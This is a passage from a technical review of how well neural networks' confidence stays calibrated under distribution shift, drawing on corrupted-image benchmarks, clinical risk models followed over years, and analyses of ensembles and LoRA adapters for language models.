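The ranking of methods varied by dataset. Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST's images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways by growing amounts. Accuracy fell about equally for all methods, while their Brier scores diverged. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin after a large shift, because it was less often confidently wrong. However, it was very hard to train on larger datasets. The study has no ImageNet result for the full version, and the method's median ECE on Criteo was 0.254.

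The Criteo task is to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement, from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To imitate codes that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced categorical values with random ones, and made the shift stronger by raising the probability of replacement. Temperature scaling made the median ECE worse, at 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the plain network, and also worsened the Brier score. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, but their ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the values were random.

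A breakdown of the Criteo Brier scores shows that most of the deterioration came from reliability, the calibration part. In the invented example, most of the rise came from lost accuracy. The two breakdowns are not quite comparable, because the Criteo one concerns clicks rather than right and wrong answers, so its uncertainty term depends only on the share of clicks and doesn't change under corruption. Still, a rise in the raw Brier score does not always mainly reflect lost accuracy.

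The text and genomics tests instead included inputs that belonged to none of the classes the network was trained on. No available answer is right for such inputs, so a good network should be unsure. For text, the researchers trained a small network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested it on posts about the other ten and on sentences from an unrelated collection. For genomics, they trained on ten classes of bacteria and added sequences from sixty others at test time. Only ensembles were consistently less certain on posts from the unfamiliar topics, and temperature scaling made little difference there. Ensembles also did best on the bacteria, but with known and unknown classes mixed together, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

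### What artificial damage can establish

Each increase in severity adds noise to the same photographs and leaves their labels unchanged, so if ECE rises at each step, the noise is the cause. Methods can also be compared directly, because each one gets identical inputs.

The median over the 80 settings depends on which corruptions researchers chose, and it gives a rare corruption as much weight as a common one. A road camera in Norway will record a lot of snow and perhaps no frosted glass. The five severity levels are also not equal steps, and level 3 fog may degrade a model far more than level 3 brightness. An ECE of 0.127 therefore does not predict the ECE in any particular deployment. The ranking of the methods is more informative, though results on MNIST and Criteo show that it can also change with the data.

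Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity range as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for altering a model's internal representations, omits the highest level, 5, because the damage often hides the object. That is sensible for testing accuracy, but these images seem worth keeping for testing confidence, because a well-calibrated network can still respond correctly to them by giving a low probability.

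Corruptions also don't change the link between object and label, so they can't imitate two hospitals that apply different diagnostic standards to the same scan. Determining whether natural shifts degrade confidence in the same way requires separate evidence.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean images stops working

Suppose a two-class network's raw scores always differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If 90% of its answers on clean images are right, the best temperature is 1.37, because 3 / 1.37 = 2.2 and a difference of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90. If corruption lowers accuracy to 70% without changing the scores, the best temperature rises to 3.54. The developer can't calculate this without labels for the corrupted images, so the temperature stays at 1.37, the confidence stays at 0.90, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

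Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, tentatively attribute the failure to this dependence on the error rate. Wrong answers add much more to the negative log-likelihood than right ones, so the more of them a calibration set contains, the more the fitted correction lowers confidence. To test this, they resampled their ImageNet calibration set, which had about 0.27 wrong answers for every right one, to contain more or fewer errors. They then refitted the correction and applied it to ordinary test images. ECE was low when the ratio stayed close to the original and grew as the ratio moved away from it, so changing the share of errors was enough to spoil the correction even without any image corruption.

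Their remedy is to fit two corrections, one on the ordinary calibration set and one on a resampled set with ten times as many wrong answers as right ones, and to blend them. The weight on the ordinary correction is

α = (mean confidence on the new data) / (mean confidence on the old data).

Zou and colleagues report that this generally improves calibration on shifted images without needing labels for them. But the weight changes only if the model's mean confidence falls. The overconfident model in the earlier example has the same mean confidence before and after the shift, so α is 1 and the method applies the old correction unchanged. The method can therefore help only a network whose confidence already falls at least a little under the shift.

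In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2019 comparison as evidence that such after-the-fact corrections are weak under shift. They try to build calibration into training instead.

### Newer networks, from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 networks are small and old by current standards, but one part of the pattern also holds in heavily pretrained networks. Corruption still tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Whether this increases ECE depends on how over- or underconfident the network was on clean data.

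*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet-C with all 19 kinds of corruption. As severity increased, ECE rose for three older designs (ResNet, Swin and the Vision Transformer ViT), as in 2019, but fell for three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), even though their accuracy fell too. The newer networks are underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for instance, classifies 86.2% of them correctly but has an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the less accurate ViT.

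A shift can improve ECE. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of 77%, for an ECE of 0.09. If corruption lowers accuracy to 60% and confidence to 58%, ECE falls to 0.02. Confidence has again dropped less than accuracy, by 19 points compared with 26, but the network started out underconfident, so the gap narrowed. ECE can't show this because it discards the sign of the gap. An evaluator who also reports mean confidence minus accuracy will see it.

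The same underconfidence explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift. On clean data, scaling raises an underconfident network's probabilities to match its accuracy, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset a drop in accuracy under shift. It cut ConvNeXt's clean ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, it left ECE higher than no correction did, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Three more elaborate corrections also did worse than none at those severities.

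Newer networks have not clearly solved the problem. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate, as it had for older networks. They suspect that the newer networks are well calibrated on ImageNet because they were pretrained on vast amounts of similar pictures. They didn't test this, since it would mean training many large networks from scratch. If they are right, a result on web photographs is weak evidence of how a network will behave once it is adapted to a narrow field. Many such networks are adapted in this way before they reach users.

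The advantage of ensembles has been replicated, with exceptions. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, used ensembles as a baseline for their own method, which needs less compute. On ImageNet-C, the ECE of a single pretrained ViT rose from about 4% to about 10% as the corruptions became more severe, while ensembles of four stayed near 1–2%. All four members started from the same pretrained network, so they were less independent than the ten networks in the 2019 ensembles. An ensemble of wide residual networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, was much worse calibrated, with an ECE above 16% on corrupted images. Corruption doesn't explain all of that error, because the ensemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was 22.9%, against 15.6% for a single network, according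 to figures that Şuteu and Şerban took from an earlier paper.

Not every study reports enough to check the pattern. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) gives accuracy and Brier scores for deep ensembles of transformers on ImageNet-C:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 49.5% | 36.0% |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

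For these ensembles, each Brier score is within 0.02 of 1.12 minus the accuracy. The objection about redundancy is therefore correct here, since the Brier score adds almost nothing to the accuracy, and only a separate calibration measure could show how their confidence changed.

There is little evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked three of them, including the long-superseded GPT-4V, to state their confidence about corrupted images. All three were overconfident wherever there were enough answers to judge, and GPT-4V was the best calibrated. The samples were so small that the calibration plots pool all severities, so they don't show how calibration changes as corruption gets worse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tests two small models on degraded images and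 compares their stated confidence with confidence read from their internal probabilities. Temperature scaling failed there too. The paper's explanation is that rescaling can't add information about which answers are wrong if the original confidence values contain none.

The most severe failures come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each without changing the encoder. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities. Averaged over the encoders, accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third level of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth. Average ECE at the third level was 0.400, nearly all of it from overconfidence, so mean confidence must still have been near 0.74. Temperature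 scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left ECE almost unchanged at 0.403. Ensembles of five classifiers helped only partly, but all five used the same frozen encoder, which limited how much their predictions could differ. At the fifth level of cloud, a rule that sets aside low-confidence predictions would have kept nearly all the predictions.

Results on clean images were almost useless for choosing the encoder with the best calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and the third level of cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy, so about 70% of encoder pairs kept their order. For ECE, τ was 0.07, so about 54% of pairs kept their order, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 16 encoders, any single value of τ is imprecise, but agreement fell as severity increased for all three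 corruptions.

Encoders pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident under corruption than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, their ECEs on clean images were 0.023 and 0.024 respectively. At the third level of cloud, these rose to 0.44 and 0.25. The satellite encoders' internal representations changed less under corruption, yet lost as much of the information that the task needs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesise that the classifier on top therefore received nearly the same numbers as before and stayed just as confident, but their evidence for this is correlational.

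General robustness benchmarks now routinely measure calibration alongside accuracy. But when Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers from their own field that introduce models for satellite and aerial images, they found none that reported any calibration measure.

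## Studies of shifts that arise in practice

On corrupted images, temperature scaling became less effective as the corruption grew more severe, and ensembles usually stayed better calibrated than single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether results like these hold for natural shifts. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and measured ECE and the Brier score on data like the training data and on data from other sources.

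### Eight tasks without artificial damage

Four of the tasks are medical. The researchers trained networks to grade breast density on 169,758 mammograms from one scanner model, then tested them on six other sets, five of them from different scanners. For eye disease, they trained on photographs from the United States and tested on others from France and India, with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras. For the other two tasks, they trained on chest X-rays from one archive and tested on X-rays from another, and trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others.

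The other four tasks use everyday pictures. Two of them keep the broad classes but change the subgroups within each class, and a third moves wildlife cameras to new places. The fourth trains on photographs and tests on paintings, sketches and clip art, which is closer to a designed test than to anything a deployed system is likely to meet. (The paper's introduction also mentions satellite images, but none of the eight datasets contains any.)

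Of the 420 networks, 240 started from random weights and 180 from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained each network in one of five ways. One was ordinary training, and the others aimed to reduce overconfidence:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number. With four classes and the study's setting of 0.05, the true class gets 0.9625 and each of the others 0.0125.
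- Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for concentrating probability on few classes.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.
- The last method combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation.

The combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when networks were trained from random weights without later correction. On the two subgroup tasks, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. But when the researchers corrected confidence after training, the five methods hardly differed. A developer who plans to make such a correction therefore has little reason to change the training.

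Starting from a foundation model made a larger difference. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even those with one of the best corrections. Size doesn't explain this, since calibration tended to get worse as networks trained from scratch got bigger, and a foundation model did better than a network of the same design trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, and the comparison doesn't control for accuracy, so some of their advantage in ECE may simply follow from their higher accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that pretrained networks became less calibrated on corrupted photographs of skin lesions, which is consistent with this result because a network's calibration can degrade under shift and still be better than that of a network trained from scratch.

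### Gains under shift and losses on familiar data

Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten corrections applied after training, including temperature scaling. For some of these, they added photographs of textures unrelated to the task to the calibration data, in a ratio of about one to ten. They gave each photograph a target of equal probability for every class, and used the same textures for every task, including those with mammograms.

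For single networks, these corrections gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. Among corrections that used the textures, the type of correction made no significant difference. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based scaling, which was designed for shifted data and computes a separate temperature for each image from the overall size of its raw scores. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. It helped substantially with mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and changed little on three other tasks.

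The two-class network from the previous section, whose raw scores always differ by 3, shows why texture photographs can help. Temperature scaling brought its confidence on clean images to 0.90, equal to its accuracy. Now add one texture photograph for every ten calibration images, and suppose the scores differ by 3 on those too. The average target for the favoured class becomes

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1 = 0.864,

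which raises the best temperature from 1.37 to 1.63 and lowers confidence to 0.864 on every image. If a shift then reduces accuracy to 70%, ECE is 0.164 instead of 0.20. On familiar data, however, it rises from 0 to 0.036. The correction hasn't detected the shift at all. It has made the network less confident everywhere, which helps wherever the network was going to be overconfident.

The experiments show the same trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar data, especially for corrections that used textures. The gain can still exceed the loss. Among networks fine-tuned from foundation models, temperature scaling with textures had the lowest average of the ECEs on shifted and familiar data on six tasks. One likely reason is that a higher temperature has less effect on very confident predictions. An increase that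 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.864 lowers one of 0.99 only to 0.98, so a network that is a little less confident on shifted images loses more confidence on them than on familiar ones.

Researchers who test only on in-distribution data would reject some of the corrections that work best under shift. They also need in-distribution results, because a test on shifted data alone can favour a network that is underconfident on in-distribution data.

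### Ensembles of three

Roschewitz and colleagues also formed ensembles by drawing three trained networks at random and averaging their probabilities. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than the individual networks, whichever correction was applied, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

Adding textures to the calibration data often worsened the calibration of ensembles. ECE under shift rose for mammograms, eye photographs and tissue slides, and rose even more on unshifted data. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence where they disagree, so a correction that lowers it further may make the ensemble underconfident.

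Correcting each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE under shift than correcting the average, although correcting the average gave a lower ECE on familiar data for five of the tasks. The average of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on familiar data, which probably offsets some of the overconfidence that appears under shift, as with newer networks on ImageNet. Correcting after averaging removes that underconfidence.

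### Clinical models followed for years

Hospital records also let researchers follow one unchanged model for years. Such models usually predict the risk of an event such as death, and they are well calibrated when the predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the event. AUROC, which medical papers call the c-statistic, measures how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't.

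Davis and colleagues, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75. Over those years the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models overestimated risk. The overestimate grew for the regression models but stayed small for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, ran a similar test for deaths within 30 days, training on 2006 admissions and testing on later ones up to 2013. Discrimination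 again stayed stable for all seven methods, but calibration did so only for the neural network.

A heart surgery model called EuroSCORE shows the pattern most clearly. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death in hospital | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted risk divided by observed deaths | 1.4 | 2.7 |

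AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Accuracy would have been even less informative, because it would have improved while the predicted risks got much worse. A rule that predicted survival for every patient would have been right 95.9% of the time at the start and 97.2% at the end. The calibration error here therefore can't be just a restatement of lost accuracy.

For rare events, the ratio of predicted to observed cases is more informative than ECE. ECE would also look mild here, because the final gap between predicted and observed risk is 4.8 percentage points, less than half the plain network's median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But if surgeons reviewed every patient with a predicted risk above 5%, the average patient in 2011 would qualify despite a real risk of 2.8%.

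Natural shifts don't always produce overconfidence. Unlike the corrupted-image networks, EuroSCORE was underconfident about the likelier outcome, survival. Its average predicted risk of 7.6% implies an average survival probability of 92.4%, but 97.2% of patients survived.

### Why ranking can survive

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care records from the Polish region of Silesia for 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, the model's overall risk estimate is too high or too low, but it still weights patient characteristics correctly. In structural drift, those weights are out of date. The Silesian model's AUROC stayed stable while its average risk changed, which is level drift, even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between periods. These changes partly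 cancelled out.

Level drift leaves AUROC unchanged because it corresponds to adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which doesn't change the order of patients. If all patients had the average risk, a constant of about −1.05 would bring that average from 7.6% down to 2.8%. The same constant would lower a predicted risk of 60% to 34%.

Temperature scaling is the wrong tool for this because it rescales the log-odds, which moves risks above and below 50% in opposite directions. A temperature of 0.70 also lowers a predicted risk of 7.6% to 2.8%, but it raises one of 60% to 64%, when every patient's predicted risk should fall. A hospital with recent outcomes can easily correct level drift, but it needs a method that can move all risks in the same direction.

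Whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk may also depend on where it is applied. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) follows a model of severe tooth loss trained on a 2016 US health survey. By 2024, AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and the survey found 21% fewer cases than the model predicted. On data from a different national survey, AUROC was 0.868, slightly higher than at the start, but there were 35% more cases than predicted. Lowering the predicted risk to correct for the first survey's 2024 results would have made predictions for the second survey worse.

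At a new hospital, a model can also make errors that no constant correction will fix. Evaluators detect these with the calibration slope, estimated by regressing observed outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) tested a thyroid cancer model at a new site. The model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but its slope was 0.304, and the number of events was only 61% of what it predicted.

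### Exceptions

Discrimination can also worsen under shift. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another and therefore harder to rank. They conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time.

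It's also unclear which type of model drifts least. Davis and colleagues found less drift in machine-learning models than in most regressions. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reviews a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes near 1 on later patients, while two decision-tree methods had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

Not every calibration error changes a decision. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found stable AUROC and some drift in calibration for delirium and sepsis, but no effect on clinical usefulness. It measured usefulness by weighing the benefit of treating patients above a risk threshold against the harm of treating others unnecessarily. Drift far from the threshold has no effect on this measure, though it could start to matter if a hospital moved the threshold.

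Small samples can hide a change in calibration. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) evaluated a model across successive variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. An index of calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.08 and then 0.12, but the interval around the last estimate ran from 0.04 to 0.47, and neither increase was statistically significant. The study concluded that the model remained accurate, but the calibration results are too imprecise to show whether the predicted risks remained reliable.

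### Four systems in daily use

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Each cell below gives the value at validation, then in the first six months of use, then afterwards.

| System | Patients | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
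| A: deterioration on the ward | 105,000 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 26,000 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 74,000 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from CT and MR scans | 55,000 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

If a model has no other error, a slope of 0.71 means that patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event about 83% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% about 17% of the time. For systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while AUROC was down by only 0.01, so someone who monitored AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late. System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period, but the confidence interval for its slope still included 1, so the slope alone might not have revealed the decline.

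Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that don't require outcomes. In all four systems, the slope tended to be lower when more inputs were missing, but it was hardly related to changes in patient demographics. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending at the time of prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately. But each system has at most 24 monthly data points, and all four belong to one organisation, so the association is a reason to track missing data but not to stop checking outcomes.

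### What makes natural shifts hard to measure

System C's predictions could not be checked until a diagnosis was confirmed, which took two to eight weeks. The system made 96,000 predictions, and at its average rate it would have made roughly 7,000 to 10,000 of them during an eight-week wait. An evaluation before release avoids this delay only if someone has already collected labelled data from the new setting.

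Shifts that arise in practice also involve several changes at once. During the EuroSCORE study, patients got older, surgeons performed fewer isolated bypass operations, and anaesthesia and aftercare improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that deaths among patients in their eighties halved over 15 years while their predicted risk stayed high, and gives better care as a probable cause.

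Using a model can change the outcomes too. If a warning leads doctors to prevent a death, the patient's survival counts as evidence that the predicted risk was too high. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Systems A and B both prompt staff to act, so some of their apparent drift could come from effective care.

These results also come from models with narrow tasks. A sepsis model predicts one event, and the hospital eventually learns whether it happened. Users can ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything, and often nobody records whether the answer was right. Years of follow-up on hospital models are good evidence that a model can still rank patients well when its probabilities have become inaccurate, but they don't show how large that error is likely to be for a language model.

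## How far ensembles limit the degradation

Ensembles were usually better calibrated than single networks, both on corrupted images and across hospitals, scanners and cameras. For the Brier score, part of this advantage follows from algebra. Take one class, with a target y of 1 if it is the true class and 0 if it isn't. If the members give it probabilities fᵢ with mean f̄, then

mean of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

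The left side is the members' average penalty, the first term on the right is the ensemble's penalty, and the last term is the variance of the members' predictions. Adding up the classes gives

members' mean Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = variance.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, build much of their analysis on this identity. (Their main text prints the difference with the wrong sign, but their appendix has it right.)

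Suppose there are two classes, and two ensemble members assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.50. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.6 and scores 0.32, a gain of 0.18 over the mean. This equals the variance between the members, since each is 0.3 away from the average on both classes and 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. If the other class were the true one, the members would score 1.62 and 0.18, the ensemble would score 0.72, and the gain would again be 0.18. An operator can therefore calculate the gain on unlabelled scans from a new hospital, but not the score itself, which depends on the labels.

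The guarantee is only that the ensemble scores no worse than its members do on average. Here the better member alone would have scored 0.02, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be. NLL has a similar guarantee. In this example, the members' mean NLL is 0.65 and the ensemble's is 0.51.

The identity also explains why large ensembles add little over small ones. If the members come from independent training runs, the expected variance among M of them is (1 − 1/M) times its value for an unlimited number. Five members therefore give 80% of the possible gain in Brier score, and ten give 90%. This is consistent with the 2019 comparison, where five networks gave most of the benefit.

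### A better score with worse calibration

Calibration has no such guarantee. Suppose two members make independent errors on a two-class task with equally common classes. Each always reports a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated.

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 68% | 32% |
| Ensemble's confidence | 0.80 | 0.50 |
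| Ensemble's accuracy | 94% | 50% |

Both members are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree. The ensemble's confidence in those cases is still only 0.80. Its ECE is 0.096, compared with 0 for each member, but its Brier score is better, at 0.26 compared with 0.32.

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, the highest probability in the result can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore never above its members' mean confidence, while its accuracy is usually at least as good as theirs. Averaging thus lowers confidence relative to accuracy, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident.

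Averaging tends to help most under shift, because shift usually makes image classifiers more overconfident. Suppose a shift lowers each member's accuracy to 65% while its confidence stays at 0.80, so each member's ECE is 0.15. The ensemble is right 77.5% of the time when the two members agree and 50% when they don't, which gives it an ECE of 0.014, lower than before the shift. But this relies on the members' errors being independent. If both members make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the ensemble's ECE is also 0.15.

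*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) reports both effects without any shift. Its ensembles had 16 members that shared one pretrained network and differed only in small sets of added weights. On CIFAR-100, where the members were underconfident, averaging raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.5% and improved the Brier score from 0.286 to 0.253, but raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.035. The paper cites Rahaman and Thiery's earlier observation that combining underconfident models increases accuracy faster than confidence. On photographs of skin lesions, where the members were overconfident, averaging lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.037.

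Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the ensemble's underconfidence on CIFAR-100. A developer who expects a shift might prefer to keep some of it, which is in effect what happened when Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the members before averaging them.

### Does disagreement react to the shift?

A common explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members agree near the training data, which constrain them all, and diverge elsewhere. Disagreement would then be a warning that no single network can give. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty in two. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

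U = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²,

which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For this measure,

ensemble's uncertainty = members' mean uncertainty + variance.

The variance is the same quantity as in the Brier identity. In the two-member case above, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.30. Adding the variance, also 0.18, gives the ensemble's uncertainty, 0.48.

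Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted tests included corrupted images, new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedures, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet. Disagreement between members was higher on shifted data, as earlier studies had found, but so was the members' own uncertainty. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

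An ensemble would be most useful for detecting shift when its members are individually confident but contradict one another. Two members that give 0.99 to different classes each have an uncertainty of only 0.02, but the variance between them is 0.48. Shift did not raise disagreement among images on which the members' own uncertainty was low, as such conflicts would have, so disagreement carried little information about the shift beyond that uncertainty.

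The test can detect such an effect where it exists. Abe and colleagues applied it to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They fitted the model to 25 points between 0 and 5 and asked for predictions between −5 and 0. The part of the model's uncertainty that corresponds to disagreement was much higher there, even after they controlled for noise in the data. They therefore advise against the common practice of reading disagreement among networks as reducible uncertainty and the members' own uncertainty as irreducible.

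Disagreement between members still improves the Brier score on both shifted and familiar data, but an ensemble does not always recognise unfamiliar inputs better than a single network. Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned 16 complete copies of a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 and used confidence to separate CIFAR-100 images from pictures of house numbers. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.748, no better than the single network's 0.764. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better, at 0.790 against 0.756. All 16 copies started from the same weights, which probably made their errors more alike.

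### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues also asked whether ensembles hold up better under shift than single networks that perform equally well on familiar data. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design, and plotted every network's error on familiar data against its error on shifted data. The single networks lay close to a straight line, so a network's error on familiar data largely predicted its error under shift. An ensemble would count as more robust only if its error under shift was lower than the line predicted.

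The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. Lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The patterns were less regular for NLL and the Brier score, but there was still no visible difference between ensembles and single networks. Mixing different designs in one ensemble didn't help, and neither did methods that imitate ensembles with less computation, such as dropout.

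Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that had similar calibration on familiar data. They could not use expected calibration error (ECE) for this, because a network's ECE on familiar data hardly correlated with its ECE under shift. Lehmann and colleagues later found much the same with satellite images. Abe and colleagues instead used the square root of the Brier score's reliability term. On this measure, the ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than the single networks.

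They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, a much wider version of the same network. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set. Some correlation is inevitable because both gains are measured against the same network's score, but these correlations were about as high as those between two ensembles with matched performance.

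This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, whose double-width networks did no better than ordinary ones under medium and heavy corruption. But Abe and colleagues chose a large network that performed as well as the ensemble, while Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width without matching the ensemble's performance. The results are consistent if extra size helps under shift only when it improves performance on familiar data, since doubling the width may not improve it enough.

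That explanation is an inference, since neither study tested the other's networks. It would be wrong if the doubled networks had been clearly better on clean images but had still gained nothing under corruption.

Evaluations should compare an ensemble with a single model of similar accuracy, as well as with one of its own members. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, because training one larger network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Their evidence is limited to image classifiers. Choosing between an ensemble and a larger single network is harder for large language models, since even one extra full copy is expensive.

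### Small added weights for language models

Most ensembles of language models therefore share one copy of the pretrained weights. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain 80,000. Each pair of matrices is part of an adapter, and each ensemble member has its own adapter. Training begins with A random and B at zero, so every member starts out identical to the pretrained model. The members then diverge because they have different initial values of A and see the training data in different orders.

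Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, built ensembles of LoRA adapters on LLaMA-13b, which newer models have long since replaced. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and loads in about six seconds, while an adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. One copy of the model with five adapters therefore needs little more than 25 GB, compared with 125 GB for five full copies.

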